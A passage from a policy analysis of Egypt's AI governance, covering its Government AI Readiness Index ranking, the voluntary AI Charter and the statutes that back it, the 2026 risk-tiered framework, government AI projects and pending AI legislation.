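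The other assessment is the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. The corrected 2025 edition puts Egypt 52nd out of 195 countries. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compiled the index, published it in January 2026 because the December 2025 version contained incorrect scores and ranks. Two reports of Egypt's place in the 2025 edition don't match the corrected table. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* gives 51st out of 195, and Farahat gives 41st out of 188.

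Egypt is still first in Africa in the corrected table, but it ranks fourth among Arab countries, behind Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, rather than third as the governorate reported. Its apparent rise from 65th place in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the compilers changed what the index measures between the two editions. It previously measured how ready a government is to use AI in public services, and now measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. That change alone could move a country several places.

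The index has six parts, which the compilers call pillars. Egypt's scores, out of 100, vary widely between them.

| Pillar | What it rewards | Egypt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national vision for AI, resources to carry it out, international cooperation | 100.00 |
| Governance | Clear principles for AI, and public bodies and rules that promote them | 67.50 |
| Resilience | Management of social, economic, environmental and security risks | 61.14 |
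| Public sector adoption | Testing and wider use of AI in government, digital public services | 60.07 |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure and data | 47.71 |
| Development and diffusion | A mature AI industry, skilled people, spread of the technology | 47.68 |

Egypt shares its perfect score for policy capacity with Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom, while the United States scores 92.5. Governments score well on this pillar mostly by having a plan and committing to it. Egypt has been good at producing plans, so its higher score does not mean it is ahead of the United States in AI.

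The Charter fits best under governance, where more than 60 countries score higher than Egypt. The compilers accept soft law as well as legislation, so the Charter's voluntary status need not have counted against it. They also intend to measure whether governments uphold people's rights, but a national score of 67.5 cannot show whether a particular ministry told a claimant that it had used a model to assess his application. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of preparedness from those that focus on governance, ethics and democratic values. An index of the second kind would suit the Charter better, though these too largely cover the policy frameworks that countries are developing.

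The governance scores also offer a rough test of the Council's hope that publishing a charter would help Egypt's ranking. Six African countries score higher than Egypt on this pillar: Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Yet Iida and colleagues report that Namibia was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with published AI ethics guidelines, so the five sub-Saharan countries in that group outscored Egypt without any. Namibia scored 52.88. The Charter may well have earned Egypt some points, but other factors evidently matter more.

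## What has become binding or been put into practice

The Charter uses the word "must" but sets no penalties, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring all 29 guidelines. It could easily break existing Egyptian statutes, though, because several of the guidelines overlap with duties those statutes impose.

### How other laws do the binding

General 7 names three kinds of law that apply to AI systems: consumer protection, personal data protection and cybercrime. These laws would apply even if the Council had not mentioned them, so the guideline adds no duty of its own. *مصر تعتزم إصدار قانون خاص بالذكاء الاصطناعى* (El-Sayed, 2026), an article in the newspaper Youm7, lists the statutes Egypt relies on while it has no dedicated AI law. They include the Consumer Protection Law (No. 181 of 2018), the cybercrime law (No. 175 of 2018) and the Data Protection Law, as well as laws on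 telecommunications, electronic signatures and intellectual property. A 2022 law on financial technology outside banking covers the use of AI to process consumers' data, so at least one sector has binding rules specific to AI.

Suppose an online shop trains a model on a customer's purchase history without asking her. The Charter's Implementation 11 calls for her express written consent "according to applicable laws". She cannot enforce that provision, but she can complain that the shop broke the Data Protection Law, and whoever hears the complaint would apply that law's rules on consent. If the law allowed what the shop did, she would lose, even if the Charter's wording supported her.

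Consumer protection law works similarly but covers less of the Charter. Law 181 protects people from unfair commercial practices, including online. If a company passed off a chatbot as a human sales agent, contrary to General 2, a customer could argue that the deception was unfair. She would have to persuade a regulator or court that the statute covered it, because the Charter's "fundamental right" gives her no legal claim by itself. The day labourer in the welfare example would find Law 181 harder to use because he is not buying anything from the ministry.

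Under General 5, the owner of an AI system should have documented procedures for putting things right after unauthorised use. The cybercrime law can punish someone who breaks into the system, but a conviction doesn't oblige the owner to write those procedures.

Many of the implementation guidelines have no obvious statute behind them. For example, no general law appears to require a company to run a pilot (Implementation 2) or to choose a simple model over a complicated one when the simple one would do (Implementation 8). The Ministry could make these duties binding without a new law by writing the Charter into its contracts with suppliers. A supplier that skipped the pilot would then be in breach and might not get paid. The Ministry could do this when it commissions government projects, a role it has under the English version of Implementation 16. The tender documents would be a place to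 start checking whether it does.

### Five years for the data protection rules

The Data Protection Law's binding duties remained hard to apply for years while its executive regulations were delayed. In 2020 parliament gave the Ministry six months to produce the regulations, but the Ministry issued them only on 1 November 2025, as Decision 816, according to AFTE. The law's supervisory authority is the Personal Data Protection Centre.

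The Charter's provisions on personal data are now backed by detailed rules and a regulator, which is not true of most of the text. But little of this is due to the Charter, because the law is almost three years older and the regulations were already overdue when the Council adopted the Charter.

AFTE also objects that the law still contains vague provisions and gives the Ministry broad powers. This is a particular problem for government AI because the Ministry supervises these projects under the Charter. A citizen who thinks a project has misused his data must rely on a law that gives broad powers to the project's own supervisor, a conflict of interest that a private company's customer doesn't face.

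Even a well-enforced data protection law would cover only part of the welfare case, because it regulates how organisations collect, process, store and transfer personal data. It would be the natural remedy if the welfare ministry had obtained the day labourer's phone records unlawfully. But the model could still misjudge people with irregular incomes even if the ministry used accurate records lawfully. The main question would then be how accurate a model has to be before a ministry may act on it. The Charter's guidelines on harm and pilots raise that question but set no standard that a claimant could enforce.

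### The 2026 framework

On 14 March 2026 the Council published a guide to a national AI governance framework and the National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI (the 2026 guidelines). The two documents cover many of the same topics as the Charter in more detail. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Egyptian Center for Responsible AI prepared them. CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI* says that the framework defines what to regulate, and the guidelines give developers, data scientists and compliance officers methods, metrics and checklists for doing it.

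The framework sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* describes them as follows.

| Tier | Systems | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | Those posing unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights | Prohibited |
| 2 (orange) | High-risk systems, including critical infrastructure and biometrics | "Dual check" |
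| 3 (yellow) | Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes | Transparency and labelling |
| 4 (green) | Standard software tools with minimal risk | Voluntary code of conduct |

The tiered system improves on the Charter's undefined "sensitive or mission-critical" category and adds a red tier of prohibited uses. How much the red tier protects citizens depends on what the Council puts in it. A list made up mostly of threats to state interests, such as sovereignty, would be very different from one that began with mass surveillance.

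Accounts of the dual check differ. The OECD's policy database entry for its *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes an assessment of ethical impact and a technical audit. Middle East AI News describes a check before the system goes into use and oversight afterwards. The descriptions are compatible, since an organisation could do both kinds of check at both times, but they leave it unclear whether a company would have to pay for two checks or four.

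Either version would help with the welfare model if the model counts as high-risk. An audit could expose the refusals of day labourers before launch, and oversight could catch them afterwards. But the published examples of high-risk systems are critical infrastructure and biometrics, and a model that decides who gets a cash payment is neither.

The OECD database lists the guide as non-binding, and the entry for OECD's *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026) gives the guidelines the same status. Middle East AI News, however, calls the dual check "mandatory" and expects enforcement measures to follow because the documents build on Egyptian law. The database is the better source on this point because a national contact point submitted both entries four days after publication and an OECD analyst updated them two weeks later, whereas the news article is a summary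 that the outlet wrote with AI assistance. "Mandatory" most likely means that the check is compulsory for anyone following the framework, much as the Charter uses "must". "Prohibited" most likely applies in the same way, since a non-binding guide can't make a system illegal, although the government could order its own departments to obey it.

None of these summaries mentions the Charter. Middle East AI News lists the framework's components as the national AI strategy, the guide, the 2026 guidelines and later guidelines for particular fields. The OECD database has a separate entry for the Charter. This suggests that the Council has added a new set of documents alongside the Charter without formally withdrawing it. It is unclear from the summaries whether the full texts cite it.

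Under the Charter's Implementation 14, every government AI project needs an impact assessment, however modest, while the framework reserves its heaviest checks for high-risk systems. A ministry that wants a simple chatbot for office opening hours must therefore answer the Charter's seven questions if both texts apply, but may need only to label the chatbot if the framework has implicitly replaced the Charter. This would be less wasteful, but the ministry would no longer have to ask whether it needs AI at all, which can save money even on harmless projects.

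AFTE's assessment, published nearly four months after the framework, treats the generative AI guidelines as the Council's latest guidance and calls for risk levels, which the framework's four tiers would partly provide. If a group that studies Egyptian AI policy could overlook the framework, a small software company could too.

### Promises in the Charter

Some of the Charter's guidelines commit public bodies to actions that outsiders in principle could check. The record is mixed, and for several of these guidelines the evidence doesn't show whether public bodies have complied.

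The yearly review with public consultation is the easiest commitment to judge. The National Council for AI wrote only that it "expected" both, so the commitment was soft. Three years have passed since April 2023, and AFTE's assessment contains no sign of a revised version or a public consultation. The 2026 guidelines could count as a review in substance. According to Middle East AI News, they also draw on UNESCO's readiness assessment, and civil society groups took part in the consultations for that assessment. On a generous reading, the Council has partly kept its promise, but the Charter led readers to expect a review of the Charter itself, with public consultation on it.

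Certification by sector regulators (General 8) has also advanced on paper. The framework makes the Software Engineering Competence Centre responsible for technical conformity and leaves compliance in particular fields to their regulators. This fills one gap in General 8, which did not specify a regulator. General 8 is still only partly fulfilled at most, because appointing a body to check systems does not mean that any system has been certified. It would be fulfilled in practice if, for example, a hospital buying diagnostic software could ask the supplier for an Egyptian certificate.

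The impact assessments in Implementation 14 are much harder to trace because the Charter doesn't require anyone to publish them. A ministry could answer all seven questions conscientiously and cancel a bad project without leaving a public record, so the lack of one would prove little about what officials did. However, the people affected cannot challenge an assessment they have never seen. AFTE raises a related doubt about the national strategy, asking what evaluation of the first strategy's applications justified extending AI to so many more sectors in the second.

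The Ministry's periodic reports to the Council (Implementation 16) are equally difficult to trace. Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026) reports that the Council met in March 2026 and approved an execution plan for the strategy, with 56 supporting indicators to monitor progress. These indicators could show whether the strategy is on schedule, but they can't replace a report that a particular ministry's model is refusing the wrong people. The newspaper's account of the meeting covers plans and policies, not individual projects.

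Two less prominent guidelines have clearer follow-up. At the same meeting, the communications minister, Raafat Hindi, highlighted an AI training programme with UNESCO for government institutions, which fits General 12. The Council also endorsed activating an open data policy and set up a temporary committee to improve access, in line with the aim of Implementation 10. Here too, progress may have to wait for a law. AFTE reads the government's open data strategy as postponing disclosure until Egypt has a data governance law and accompanying regulations.

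### Government systems in use and in development

Egypt uses AI in health care, the judiciary and agriculture, according to the International Science Council (2026), so there have been systems for the Charter's rules on government projects to cover. The speech transcription tool in the courts would make a good test case. Officials may have started using it before April 2023. If so, Implementation 14 would not have required an assessment, because it applies before a project begins. But the Charter's guidelines on monitoring and human control would still apply, because they cover systems already running.

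A useful assessment of the tool would have to cover more than average accuracy. If the tool got 95 per cent of words right, the transcript of a 4,000-word hearing would contain 200 errors, and a missing "not" could reverse a witness's evidence. If the developers trained it mostly on Cairo speech, errors would probably be more common for witnesses from Upper Egypt. The seventh question in Implementation 14 is meant to expose this kind of problem. The court would need to publish error rates by dialect and explain who corrects the transcript before a judge relies on it.

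The most detailed recent evidence of government practice concerns systems still in development. In *وزير الاتصالات أمام الشيوخ*, on the news site Veto, Hosny (2026) reports that Hindi told the Senate on 23 November 2026 that work was starting on three applications. They would forecast public revenue, give early forecasts of economic indicators such as growth, and analyse deviations in public spending. The Ministry's team had proposed trialling them in stages with the finance and planning ministries, and measuring the results and economic return before expanding them.

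This is close to the Charter's recommendations. A trial with measured results matches Implementation 2, and the Ministry has the central role that Implementation 16 gives it. Hindi also said that models should be accurate and unbiased, that people should be able to review and explain their results, and that whoever makes a decision remains responsible for it. However, he did not refer to the Charter in Veto's account, and a competent IT department would run a trial anyway. His speech shows that government policy is consistent with the Charter, but not that the Charter shaped it.

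The timing also differs. Implementation 14 requires a ministry to compare AI with other methods before a project begins, and finance ministries already have an alternative, having forecast revenue with ordinary statistics for decades. Measuring the economic return during a trial happens later, when people have already put in work and have a stake in a positive result. The officials may have made the earlier comparison too, since a short speech would not necessarily mention it.

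These are fairly safe uses to start with. A poor revenue forecast can damage a budget, but officials don't use it to decide who receives a payment, and they can compare it with actual revenue a year later. Analysing spending is more sensitive if officials treat an unusual transaction as evidence of wrongdoing. These uses could also expand quickly, because the government's data hub already connects 105 public bodies and 100 national databases. The Charter's protections for individuals will matter much more if the Ministry uses the same infrastructure to make decisions about people.

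### An AI law in drafting

Egyptian politicians have been working on AI legislation for most of the time since the Charter was published. AFTE cites a 24-article bill that the MP Amira Saber introduced in 2024. The government's second AI strategy, released in January 2025, stated that a draft law was in preparation, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Egypt*, in which the digital rights group Masaar proposes criteria for judging such a law. An August 2025 press headline cited by AFTE quoted the head of the House of Representatives' communications committee as saying that the government had prepared a new bill. El-Sayed reported on 3 November 2026 that the law was in final drafting. Because this was fifteen months after the bill was described as prepared, the report is not a reliable guide to when parliament will receive it.

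The Council intended experience with the 2026 framework to inform the law, according to Middle East AI News, but the drafters reached the final stage less than eight months after the framework's publication. That is probably too little time to learn whether the dual check catches dangerous systems, though it is enough to collect complaints about the wording.

Members of the Senate, the upper house, pressed for legislation when they debated a study by Senator Ahmed Abu Hashima on using AI to manage the economy and public finances. Abu Hashima, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, asked for three laws, according to Ali (2026) in *الماكينة غلطت.. مين يتحاسب* (roughly, "The machine got it wrong, so who answers for it?"). General 10 leaves that question open. He also wanted sensitive data and the servers that store them to stay in Egypt whatever the cost, according to Nabil (2026) in *أبو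 هشيمة يطالب بتشريعات لتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Charter has no such rule, though it calls for foreign companies to train their models on local data.

Ali and Kamel (2026) reported in *بحضور 3 وزراء.. الشيوخ يستكمل مناقشة توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي في إدارة الاقتصاد* that on 24 November the Senate approved a committee report on the study and referred the study to the president. This puts political pressure on the government but creates no legal duties. The day before, Hindi had told senators that his ministry would keep studying what legislation each stage of its three applications required. He may have meant only rules for those applications, so his remark doesn't necessarily contradict the report that the general law is nearly ready.

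Hosny (2026), in *نص مشروع قانون أمام النواب بشأن تنظيم التعليم الرقمي واستخدامات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports that the MP Bassam El-Sawaf has proposed a narrower bill on digital education and the uses of AI. According to its explanatory memorandum, pupils should be introduced to programming, data science and AI before university. This is closest to General 12, on education, and far from a general right to contest an automated decision.

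Until the government publishes its own draft, outsiders cannot tell which Charter guidelines it would make enforceable. Copying the guidelines into a statute would not be enough for some of the most important ones, including General 4, General 10 and Implementation 14, because the statute would have the same gaps that the welfare case exposed.
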